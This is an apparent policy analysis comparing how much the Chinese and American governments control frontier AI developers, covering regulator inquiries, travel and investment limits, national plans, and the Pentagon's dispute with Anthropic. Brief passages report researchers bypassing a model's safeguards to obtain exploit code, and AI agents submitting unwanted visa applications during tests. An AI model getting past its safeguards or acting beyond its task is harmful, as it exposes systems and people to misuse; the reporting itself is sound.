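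The regulator picked DeepSeek and Moonshot because of examples in Anthropic's report. Alibaba would have been the obvious target if the concern had been distillation. Asianet Newsable's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Reportedly Face China Scrutiny Over Anthropic Claims* describes two of the examples. Engineers building a case-management system for a city police force sent requests to DeepSeek, which forwarded them to Claude along with data for matching a person's movements to police records and national identity numbers. Moonshot forwarded requests involving footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them near army facilities. According to Bai's *La Cina indaga su DeepSeek e Moonshot* (2026), Anthropic's report also describes a Kimi user whom Anthropic thought was probably linked to the PLA.

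These accusations come from a competitor, Anthropic, which was reportedly preparing to go public. The CAC evidently took them seriously enough to send people. If they are broadly true, two of China's best-known laboratories were sending police data to an American company, and the regulator learned of it from that company's report. Officials who directed the laboratories' daily work would have been much more likely to know already.

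Neither company has commented, and no penalty has become public. A month later the state-media account that announced DeepSeek's export registration cited the company as an example of how smoothly the new system worked, so the inquiry had not stopped its business abroad. The inquiry could still affect research, because a company barred from sending customers' requests to Claude loses a cheap source of training data, whatever the reason for the ban.

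### After success, and mostly to stop

| Case | Who acted, and how | Legal basis | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, November 2020 | Financial regulators and the Shanghai exchange halted a share sale | Listing rules and new draft lending rules | Official notices; the motive from unnamed officials | No listing; founder gave up control |
| DeepSeek staff travel, March 2025 | Company executives, perhaps at officials' prompting | None named | Three unnamed people | Unknown |
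| DeepSeek investors, March 2025 | Zhejiang government screened them | None named | Two unnamed people | Founder later chose investors on his own terms |
| AI staff travel, May and September 2026 | Government agencies required approval, later for some relatives too | Possibly the exit and entry rules | Unnamed people, one outlet | Controls widening |
| American capital, April 2026 | Planning ministry and others told companies to refuse it without clearance | None published | Press reports | Unclear |
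| Manus, April 2026 | Investment security review office ordered the sale undone | Foreign Investment Law and review measures | Official announcement | Sale reversed; founders still in charge |
| DeepSeek and Moonshot data, September 2026 | CAC summoned and interviewed staff | Data security laws | Unnamed people, one outlet | No public penalty |

In every reported case, the state acted on a company that had already succeeded. Officials let Manus move to Singapore in 2025 and intervened only when Meta announced it was buying the company. The controls at DeepSeek came within weeks of R1 becoming famous. This pattern is partly due to press coverage, because few reporters would write about an official holding up an obscure start-up that then failed. The state also controls companies before they succeed, since every public chatbot goes through filing before launch, but this rarely makes news.

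Nearly all the reported interventions blocked something. The main exception is Ant, because regulators also told it how to reorganise, but they were dealing with it as a lender. In the AI cases, the state tried to keep people, companies, ownership or data from reaching the United States, whereas the campaign of 2020 to 2022 mostly targeted the power of platforms within China. None of the reports describes an official telling a laboratory what kind of model to train. The closest case is DeepSeek, which was reportedly encouraged to train on Huawei's chips, but that concerned the hardware and not the kind of model.

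### Companies that went their own way

In December 2025, four months after the first reports of that encouragement, The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing its next major model on several thousand of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Washington bars from China. This broke American rules more clearly than Chinese ones. Beijing may have been content for its most famous laboratory to have the best hardware, in which case DeepSeek was not defying the Chinese government. Moonshot and Alibaba rented Nvidia chips abroad for years, and no one has reported an order to stop. Beijing evidently tolerated a good deal of computing abroad while it restricted imports of similar chips.

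Founders have also held on to their positions better than Ma did. Liang still controls DeepSeek after two funding rounds, and Xiao's team still runs Manus even though he tried to sell it to an American company. Unlike Ma, neither man had criticised regulators in public, which may be the more important difference.

Companies also win changes to rules. According to UDN's *DeepSeek和MiniMax 完成AI模型出海登記*, lawyers from the Beijing firm Dacheng said the October draft of the export catalogue incorporated several of the companies' concerns and suggestions. The lawyers were speaking to a state-media account that wanted to reassure exporters. The evidence for an earlier case depends less on trusting the source. In December 2023 the publishing regulator proposed limits on spending in online games, and Tencent's shares fell by about 12% in a day. A month later the draft had disappeared from the regulator's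 website, and Reuters reported that the official responsible had lost his post.

No developer is publicly known to have refused a direct order without consequences. In the contrary cases, companies used the discretion officials had left them, and officials gave them more when a rule's drawbacks became obvious. These cases don't show what would happen if a company and officials wanted opposite things and neither gave way.

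### What never becomes a story

A few newsrooms produced most of this evidence. The Information broke the stories about DeepSeek's travel limits, its Blackwell chips and the CAC inquiry, and Qianer Liu co-wrote the first and last of these. Bloomberg published both reports of wider travel controls. Dozens of articles repeated these stories, which makes the evidence look broader than it is, and some introduced errors. The Next Web's account of the May controls dates the first DeepSeek case to 2026 instead of 2025 and describes private companies' researchers as handing over passports, while the Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times describes a need for approval.

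Reporting on these interventions has to rely on unnamed sources, since talking to a foreign reporter about them can be dangerous. But a source may know only part of the story or want to make an official's request sound firmer than it was. Where later events have allowed a check, the sources have a mixed record. They were right that Beijing objected to the Manus deal, but one of them was wrong about whether it could be undone.

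A larger gap in the public record is compliance that goes unreported. When a founder drops a plan after a phone call from an official, there is no order or lawsuit, and often no leak. StepFun gave up its offshore holding company in the same month as the Manus order, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials insisted, hinted or said nothing. If most control worked this way, the published cases would be the few in which quiet pressure had failed. Reports would also be scarce if officials mostly left the laboratories alone, so their scarcity should not count as evidence for either view.

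The cases are good evidence of a state veto that extends abroad and to family members, and fair evidence of state steering on money and travel. They show no sign of command, or of allocation unless keeping researchers in the country counts.

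## Whether the state sets the research goals

An official who halts a share sale or refuses a trip is responding to a decision the company has already made. A state that commanded its developers would act earlier, by telling them what to build. Evidence of this would appear in national plans, leaders' speeches, researchers' accounts of their own work, and state-run laboratories.

### What the plans ask for

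The State Council issued its first national AI plan in July 2017, aiming to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. China's share of global equity investment in AI start-ups rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017, according to the Carnegie Endowment, though a plan published halfway through the year cannot explain all of the increase. At the time, Chinese leaders thought of AI as a set of applications, such as recognising faces and speech. Chinese companies came to dominate the world market for facial recognition, but ChatGPT caught them unprepared. If the 2017 plan set the industry's research goals, it did not direct companies towards the technology behind ChatGPT, which turned out to matter most.

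In April 2025 the Politburo held its first study session on AI since 2018. The official summary, translated as Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), reports that Xi Jinping called for a "new structure for leveraging national capabilities". Xi wanted concentrated effort on high-end chips and basic software, but otherwise described an innovation system led by companies and strongly oriented toward applications. Kristy Loke, a researcher who commented on the session in DigiChina's *Forum*, also reads the new structure as a balance between state support and the market. The phrase can sound like command because under the old version of that structure, planners chose a target, such as the atomic bomb, and assigned scientists and factories to it. The summary does not mention general AI, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of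 mental work.

The "AI Plus" programme followed in August 2025. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) calls for smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It covers factories, farms, schools, clinics and government offices at length but gives the models one paragraph, which supports "multi-path technology exploration" and does not mention general AI. A later document on manufacturing, which CSET translated, calls for the deep application of three to five general-purpose models in that sector. Targets like these indicate where developers will find customers but leave them to decide how to improve their models.

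The Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030, which the legislature passed in March 2026, goes a little further. It mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the previous plan, by Martin Chorzempa's count in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the plan. In EUCLERA's translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, a sentence encouraging AI agents, robots and swarms ends with a clause about "actively exploring pathways towards general AI". A separate list of scientific projects includes a proposal, under brain science, to build a "brain-inspired general intelligence system".

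The research firm Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention artificial general intelligence. Johanna Costigan, writing in the DigiChina collection, gives the mention less weight. She notes that the Chinese term literally means "general-purpose" AI, which describes what a tool is used for rather than how human its intelligence is, and that the government's 2026 work report omits the subject. Her point about wording is weak, because Chinese researchers use the same term for what Americans call AGI. The Politburo also used it in April 2023, when it called for attention to the field's development. Her point about the work report is better. Officials included general AI in the five-year plan but not in the one-year report, which suggests a research topic with no deadline.

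### Who would build it, and with what money

The plan does not assign general AI to anyone. It calls for national laboratories to lead the major national science projects and for companies to have a larger part in national decisions on innovation. Leading firms that take on state research tasks would have more freedom to choose their technical route, their partners and how they spend the money. Ben Murphy, who manages translation at CSET, finds it ironic that a five-year plan, a relic of Stalinist economics, hands power to companies. In the DigiChina collection, he says the reason is that too many Chinese discoveries happen in state universities and never reach a product.

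These freedoms apply to work the state pays for. Granting them implies that officials have had more say over such projects than they now want. A company that pays for its own research, as DeepSeek did until 2026, did not need such permission.

The plan is less of a mobilisation for AI than press coverage suggests. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that China will use "extraordinary measures" to become a leader in AI, quantum technology and other fields. But in EUCLERA's translation, the chapter on core technologies attaches "unconventional measures" to chips, machine tools, scientific instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. AI models appear in the next section, which uses milder language. The state apparently intends to concentrate its effort on the parts of the industry that American export controls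 hurt.

None of the texts from 2025 and 2026 gives a funding figure for general AI. The largest estimate of state spending is that state-guided funds put more than $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. It comes from economists cited by the New York Times, in an article relayed by the Greek news site Enikos. Three of the five independent developers were founded in 2023, so they can have received very little of that money. The national AI fund has 60 billion yuan for the whole industry, while Alibaba alone has promised 380 billion yuan over three years for cloud and AI infrastructure.

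Plans published later in 2026 follow the same pattern. In September, the industry and planning ministries issued a plan for electronics and information technology with a revenue target of 30 trillion yuan by 2030, according to CursDeGuvernare's *Planul pe 5 ani al Chinei privind AI și cipurile*. The plan's AI measures concern computing supply, compatibility between chips and models, and the spread of smart devices. Kumari's *Beyond AI* reports that the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the largest state research body, lists AI alongside quantum technology, fusion and brain-computer interfaces in its own five-year plan.

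### Superhuman AI as a danger

Observers disagree about whether Beijing wants artificial general intelligence (AGI). *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (The Wire China, 2025) calls the idea of a two-sided race misleading because Chinese strategy puts long-term development first. *China is running multiple AI races* (Brookings) says the United States is obsessed with AGI, while China is competing in several races. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes officials as focused on widespread domestic use that they can monitor and steer.

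The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* takes the other side, arguing that AGI and wide adoption are parts of one strategy in which the state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, and expects firms like Alibaba and ByteDance to turn breakthroughs into products. Its evidence includes a speech in which Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, called AGI a certainty and artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal. The speech is good evidence of Alibaba's aims but much weaker evidence of the Politburo's, since the Politburo has not adopted Wu's goal in any public text. The Five-Year Plan clause does show that the leadership has some interest in AGI, but it calls for exploring the subject, which falls well short of making it a national target.

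Officials mostly discuss AI that might surpass people as a risk. The CAC's 2025 safety framework warned that sudden leaps in intelligence could lead AI to compete with humanity for control, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026). Xi told a conference in July 2026 that AI must always stay under human control. In September, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, listed threats to Party rule among AI's dangers and called AI the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States.

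In mid-November *Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals of its own and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a blog post that collects Chinese reactions, reports that the analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in an outlet this authoritative. The *Qiushi* article did not call for a slowdown, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view. Such warnings are compatible with a secret programme, since the nuclear powers have warned about nuclear weapons while building them, but they make it less likely that the leadership has failed to think about the matter.

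### What founders and researchers describe

The developers' stated goals are more ambitious than the state's, and DeepSeek's predate the state's. In April 2023 its parent, High-Flyer, announced that it would concentrate its resources on AGI, and a senior executive added that the company was not pursuing AGI in order to trade shares. No national plan called for this. Moonshot's founder has also described AGI as a long-term aim.

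DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave an unusually detailed account of how the company chooses its research in a July 2024 interview with the Chinese business outlet 36Kr. He said that people generally found their own tasks and that anyone with an idea could use the training cluster without approval. One of DeepSeek's best-known inventions, a more efficient form of attention (the step in which a model weighs each word against the others), began as a young researcher's personal interest. Liang had reason to describe the company this way because he was competing for talent. He was also speaking before DeepSeek became famous, when few officials had reason to take an interest in its experiments. Still, his account fits DeepSeek's many published methods for getting more out of few chips, a problem that a company in its position would choose to work on without state direction.

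Chinese developers have more recently talked about building systems that improve themselves. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs, who has the impression that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. Some engineers at leading Chinese laboratories told Mint that an existential threat seemed distant because they still trailed the Americans by months or more. A few interviews cannot represent the whole industry, and an engineer in China would be unwise to complain to a foreign newspaper about state direction. But their American competitors share the goals these people describe, and official documents have so far mentioned those goals late or not at all.

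### The state's own laboratories

The state does set research goals in the institutes it funds, so their work is a useful comparison with that of the companies. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which the science ministry and the city of Beijing backed from 2018, was once ahead of the companies. In June 2021 it announced Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. The counts are not quite comparable, since only part of Wu Dao was active at a time. Tang Jie, the Tsinghua professor who led the work, was also a founder of Zhipu. The academy continued to publish open models, but the competition to build the largest ones moved to companies, and some of the academy's know-how moved with its researchers.

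The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state laboratory founded in 2020, also trains general-purpose models. It built Intern-S1, a large model for scientific work released in July 2025, by training Alibaba's Qwen3 further on scientific data. This was a sensible use of a free model, but the laboratory would have had less reason to do it if it could match the private developers, which suggests that the best base models were coming from them.

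Other state-backed projects took a different technical route. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, set up with state backing in 2020, openly aims at AGI. It is headed by Zhu Songchun, who came from the University of California, Los Angeles, and has chosen not to pursue very large language models, according to CSET. In Wuhan, an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has worked with Huawei and a local development zone since 2021 on embodied AI, which learns by interacting with its surroundings. According to CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development*, there are plans to extend this work nationwide, and it could matter far more than DeepSeek's earlier work. National and local governments have also funded embodied AI centres in coastal cities, according to CSET's *China's Embodied AI*.

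Embodied AI may yet prove the better direction, but so far the Chinese models that CAISI has chosen to evaluate have come from private companies. The difference in direction also suggests that the state has limited control over those companies. If officials believed in embodied AI and could command the private developers, we might expect them to have moved some of the country's best people onto it. Instead, the state paid for embodied AI research in its own institutes and left DeepSeek and Moonshot to work on language models.

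### A free-for-all

Qian argues in *China's AI Landscape* that there is little or no central plan for the industry. She analysed more than 6,000 entries in official registers up to November 2025, most of them for individual algorithms that generate content. Private companies have filed most of the models since 2023. State companies and institutes are becoming more active but remain secondary. China Telecom had five models, China Mobile three and the computer maker Inspur seven. Many other state bodies filed specialised tools, such as a civil engineering model from Tongji University.

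Much of the push that outsiders attribute to Beijing comes from local governments. Xuhui, a district of Shanghai, raised its reward for filing a model from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025, and Hangzhou offers up to 50 million yuan for a foundation model. Five provinces account for over 80% of filings. Qian warns that some filings may exist mainly to collect the subsidies.

Registers of AI models are weak evidence of whether the state directs research, as Qian partly acknowledges. They leave out military and internal models, and they record families of models, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry. The number of companies filing also doesn't show who chose their goals. Qian concludes that China has a hybrid system in which local governments use money to compete for developers, which is better supported than her bolder subtitle, "a free-for-all, not a central plan".

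### A stage and a show

Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, sums up the system with the official slogan that the government builds the stage and enterprises put on the show. The stage consists of electricity, data centres, chips and trained people. Power companies plan wind farms and transmission lines together with computing hubs. Procurement rules, tax breaks and informal guidance to state-linked data centres guarantee demand for Chinese chips. Universities shift quotas and funding toward computing and engineering. Companies then compete using these resources, an arrangement Yu calls managed pluralism.

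Yu's account explains how the state can matter so much without any record of orders to a laboratory. But it would be hard to prove wrong, because most governments with an industrial policy build some kind of stage, and the account does not settle what happens when a company wants to do something officials dislike. It also gives the state too much credit for building the stage. Alibaba's spending plan is more than six times the size of the national AI fund, and DeepSeek bought roughly 10,000 advanced chips with its founder's trading profits before the United States restricted them.

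### Obedience in advance

Nye and Sun (2026), in *PRC Tech Firms Practice Proactive Alignment*, a Jamestown Foundation article, see much more state influence. They argue that after the campaign of 2020 to 2022, companies learned to adopt the Party's goals before anybody told them to. Older platforms changed course. Alibaba, for example, announced its spending plan within days of Xi's meeting with entrepreneurs in February 2025. Nye and Sun describe newer developers as "policy-native". DeepSeek avoided foreign investors, published its models under a permissive licence and gave Chinese chipmakers early access to V4. Zhipu moved its training to Huawei's chips. In this account, officials rarely need to give orders because the state controls computing power and companies must show loyalty to get it.

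If they are right, the absence of orders would not be reassuring, because a founder who has absorbed the Party's priorities might choose the same research as one who takes instructions. But nearly every example also has an ordinary commercial explanation. The US government had put Zhipu on a trade blacklist in January 2025, so Huawei was the obvious supplier. Even so, Zhipu's next model was reportedly at risk of delay in November 2026 because of American limits on rented chips, although the company had supposedly stopped using American hardware. Alibaba's commercial motive was to sell more cloud services.

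DeepSeek published open models before the government's work report endorsed open-source communities in March 2026. Nye and Sun interpret this as a company anticipating the state, but the state could as easily have adopted a policy from a company that had succeeded. Their method cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

Some companies have done little to anticipate what Beijing wants. They lined up to buy Nvidia's H200 chips while Beijing was pressing them to buy Chinese ones, and Manus sold itself to Meta.

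Nye and Sun also overstate Shanghai's computing vouchers, putting them at 6 billion yuan, ten times what the city announced. The Shenzhen grants they cite were at most 10 million yuan per company, which is very little for a frontier developer. The state's influence over computing comes mainly from import permits and perhaps from Huawei's order book.

Sun gives a more modest version of the argument in the DigiChina collection, writing that the state has made alignment "the cheapest market option" and "is not directing firms to build specific models". That version fits the evidence. The Jamestown article goes well beyond the evidence when it concludes that alignment is now the companies' main objective and that profit follows from it.

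### Confidence and control

The Carnegie Endowment describes a cycle in which the state tightens control in confident years, which helps explain why accounts from different times differ so much. The best-documented turn in this cycle is the loosening in 2023. The CAC's first draft of the generative AI rules required training data and answers to be true and accurate, which no developer could guarantee. After scholars held roundtables and Baidu and others lobbied, the final text was softer. The economy had grown by only 3.1% in 2022, and a leading Chinese scholar of AI law titled her analysis "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security".

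In 2026 the state tightened some controls on AI companies and loosened others. Researchers noticed an air of confidence in the Five-Year Plan, according to MIT FutureTech, and in the same year officials tightened restrictions on travel, foreign investment and the export of technology, as the theory predicts. Yet the plan offers companies more freedom in choosing how to do research. Officials may regard what leaves the country and how companies invent things inside it as separate matters. In each of Carnegie's four periods, the state varied its rules, its funding and its tolerance, but it did not take over the choice of research at the leading private firms in any of them.

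### No known national project

No credible public report from the second half of 2026 describes a Chinese state project for general AI that gathers people and chips from several developers under one command. The 2025 scenario *AI 2027* imagined this happening by mid-2026. In the second half of that year, the ministries consulted developers about exports, approved chip purchases company by company and investigated data leaks, which suggests that they had not merged the laboratories.

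The nearest thing to a national project is an AI system for scientific research that runs on the state's supercomputing network. It opened on 23 December 2025, a month after President Trump announced the Genesis Mission, a US programme of AI for science. The Star's *China launches super-powered AI science system* (2026) describes it as able to conduct high-level research on its own. It is a tool for scientists across the country, and nothing in the article suggests that it is meant to train a frontier model or that private developers had to join.

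Two lines in the Five-Year Plan could lead to greater state direction of AI research. One proposes feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale intelligent computing clusters", and the other proposes a new task-oriented, cross-disciplinary way of organising algorithm research. Either might turn out to be ordinary grant-making. A state-owned cluster of several hundred thousand chips would deserve closer attention, especially if officials chose who could train on it.

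The lack of public evidence of a state-run frontier project is only limited proof that none exists, because the state could keep one secret. Epoch AI followed the growth of Huawei's Horinger site from satellite images, so a rival to the largest American data centres would be hard to hide. A smaller project would be easier to hide. DeepSeek stayed near the frontier with the equivalent of about 20,000 H100s, and the state could place that many chips in an existing data centre without outsiders noticing. Staff would be harder to hide than chips, because few people know how to train frontier models, they publish, and competitors notice when they leave.

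The plans and speeches are evidence that the state steers AI development, chiefly toward applications and Chinese hardware. It commands only the institutes it funds, whose models trail those of private developers. There is no public evidence that it sets the research goals of DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba or their main competitors.

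## How much control the American government has

State control over AI developers distinguishes China from the United States only if the American government has less of it. That comparison would have been easy in 2025, when the Trump administration was removing AI rules. But in 2026 the administration cut Anthropic, one of America's leading developers, off from defence work and issued an order that took the company's newest model off the market. Both cases involve Anthropic, so the American evidence depends on one firm about as heavily as the Chinese evidence depends on DeepSeek.

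### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year contract worth up to $200 million and signed similar contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI. The maximum value of one such contract is about twice what the PLA's 243 suppliers without a reported state owner together earned from two years of published AI contracts. On the public record, American laboratories do far more business with their own armed forces than Chinese ones do, though secret Chinese contracts could reverse the comparison.

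The best account of the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which draws on emails between them. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its limits on how the military could use Claude and to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. These two existed only in the contract, because Anthropic could not see or block what the Pentagon did with the model.

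On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's executives three days to agree to provide Claude without the limits. If they refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to make it comply.

After Anthropic publicly refused, President Trump told every federal agency on 27 February to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. Hegseth's ban was probably more dangerous to Anthropic, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Claude through their clouds and have defence contracts.

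Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. The government's entire justification was a four-page memorandum, which an official wrote after two of the three measures had taken effect. Government lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin found that the Defense Production Act threat weakened Hegseth's case, because it implied that Anthropic was essential to national security. Her ruling does not stop the Pentagon from buying its AI from other companies.

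The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and read unclear wording in the government's favour because national security was at stake. The majority did not require hostile intent, although the dissenting judge would have. It also treated the Pentagon's failure to follow the required procedure beforehand as a harmless error, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

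Anthropic has challenged the ruling, but the designation was still in force in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The company can sell to the rest of the economy but not for Pentagon work. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now use the law against any American supplier whose restrictions conflict with its needs. This gives the government strong influence over laboratories that want defence money, since they have seen that setting conditions can lose them Pentagon work. However, that influence applies to the use of finished models, and Anthropic kept both its limits.

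### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted partners. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The order did not cover American users, but Anthropic shut off both models for everyone to be sure of complying, as it announced that day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It later explained that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality.

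The order came in an unpublished letter from the Commerce Department's export control bureau. Officials use these "is-informed" letters to tell one company that a particular export needs a licence, without issuing a public rule. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, said in Schneider's ChinaTalk interview *Emergency Pod* (2026) that it was unclear how the bureau's powers covered API access. China's October draft exempts API access, so the American order was stricter on this point.

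The government acted after Amazon researchers bypassed some of Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code to exploit a flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every other model the company tested, including older Claude models and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the same code. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but the government published no evidence of its own.

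Officials allowed more than 100 American companies and agencies to use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls four days later. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the decision. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. The company got its model back after training a new filter against the Amazon technique. It also promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to help with testing and a "significant" amount of computing power. Some of these promises extended work already under way, but others look like concessions.

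National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls on a specific frontier model. No comparable recall of a Chinese frontier model is publicly known, perhaps because the CAC can stop a chatbot before its launch, when few people outside the company would notice. We can't tell from one case how Washington would treat other developers. McGuire thought hostility between Anthropic and the administration might have played a part.

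### Testing before release

Ten days before the Fable order, Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an executive order that sets up voluntary testing. The director of the National Security Agency, the electronic intelligence service, decides whether a model's hacking skills make it a "covered frontier model". Its developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models. According to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026), Trump had abruptly postponed signing a nearly identical draft in May, so the administration evidently hesitated over even these limited measures.

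McGuire argues that the Fable order showed the voluntary scheme to be mandatory in practice. He has a point, since developers now know that the government might stop a model launched without its approval. But Anthropic had let the government test Fable's safeguards before the launch, and the Commerce Department stopped the model anyway. Developers may therefore conclude that they need the government's approval as well as its testing.

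Chinese officials mainly check what a chatbot says, while the American tests are optional and look at which computer systems a model can break into.

### An accord, a task force and an inquiry

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. The Associated Press reported that the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump calls the promises "morally binding", conceding that no court would enforce them.

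Five days later he put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official name for AI. The Force has 120 days to recommend rules but no known power to issue them. It will consider whether laboratories should have to report security breaches (Hindustan Times, *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). At its first meeting it set up committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement (Asianet Newsable, *Corporate, State Espionage Are 'Realities' Of The AI Race*).

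Clayton has already given at least one informal instruction. During tests, Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department's website. Clayton said on television on 17 October that "we immediately told Anthropic" to help those affected and prevent a repeat, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. He cited no law. Chinese officials work in much the same way when they summon a company.

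The Justice Department added its own task force on 5 November to target foreign states, criminal groups and fraudsters who might misuse American AI (Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*). It may therefore protect the laboratories more than it controls them.

The Federal Trade Commission, which polices competition and consumer protection, is the only civilian regulator known to be investigating the whole industry. An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that it was looking into Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. The Commission can demand documents and take companies to court, so its powers are binding, but no order or penalty has become public. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the memorandum against Anthropic, are both vice chairs of Clayton's Force, so a developer that offends one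 of these bodies may face the same people on another.

### Stakes, chips and emergency powers

The American government also owns shares in companies it considers strategic. In August 2025 it agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly by converting grants it had already promised. The stake comes with no board seat, and the government generally has to vote with Intel's board. The government holds a golden share in U.S. Steel, which lets it veto decisions such as moving the headquarters. Neither company trains frontier models, and no federal stake in Anthropic, OpenAI or Google is publicly known. Intel's closest Chinese counterpart is the partly state-owned foundry SMIC.

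American laboratories buy or rent the chips they can pay for, and the American government does not decide how many each one gets. Among frontier developers, it rations chips only to Chinese ones, through export licences and, since November, its rule on overseas data centres.

Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can make companies fill government orders ahead of others and can allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. Officials used it for ventilators and vaccines during the pandemic. These powers do not require a declared mobilisation, unlike those in China's National Defence Mobilisation Law, so on paper the American president can allocate resources more readily than the Chinese government can.

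President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the Defense Production Act to require companies to report very large training runs. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The government has never used the Act to assign chips to a laboratory or to make one build a model. Hegseth's threat to Anthropic came closest, and it is unclear whether a court would let the government compel a company to supply AI on terms the company had rejected.

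### Side by side

| Degree | Chinese instrument | Strongest evidence of use on a frontier developer | American instrument | Strongest evidence of use on a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | Filing before launch; import, investment and travel permits | Customs kept out H200 chips that the big platforms wanted | Export control order to one company | Anthropic shut off Fable 5 for more than two weeks |
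| Steering | Content rules, subsidies, state funds, informal guidance | DeepSeek trained R1 to avoid political subjects | Defence contracts, supply chain designations, voluntary testing | Pentagon shut Anthropic out over two limits on use |
| Allocation | Case-by-case approval of H200 imports | ByteDance and Tencent got about 10,000 chips each | Defense Production Act | None |
| Command | National Defence Mobilisation Law | None public | Defense Production Act | Threatened against Anthropic, never used |

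American interventions are better documented than Chinese ones. Court filings, a company statement issued the same evening and a post by a cabinet secretary record what happened to Anthropic, while most of the Chinese cases depend on unnamed sources. A count of known interventions would therefore probably overstate how active the American government is relative to the Chinese one.

### Who can contest a demand

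Anthropic sued the Pentagon, criticised it in public and won half its case. No Chinese AI developer is known to have done anything similar in China, and the order against Manus allowed no appeal. Chinese companies have had more success in American courts, where Xiaomi secured its removal from the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

But the courts are slow. Lin ruled six months after Hegseth's ban, and by June the Pentagon had finished about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic's technology, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. After her ruling, Michael declared that the company was still a supply chain risk (Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*), which was true because of the second designation.

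Courts offer even less protection against an order like the one on Fable. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export control decisions from the judicial review that normally applies to government agencies, so a company can bring mainly constitutional claims. Anthropic complied within hours and negotiated. Its public objections made the episode a national story and may have sped up the settlement, but they didn't keep the model online.

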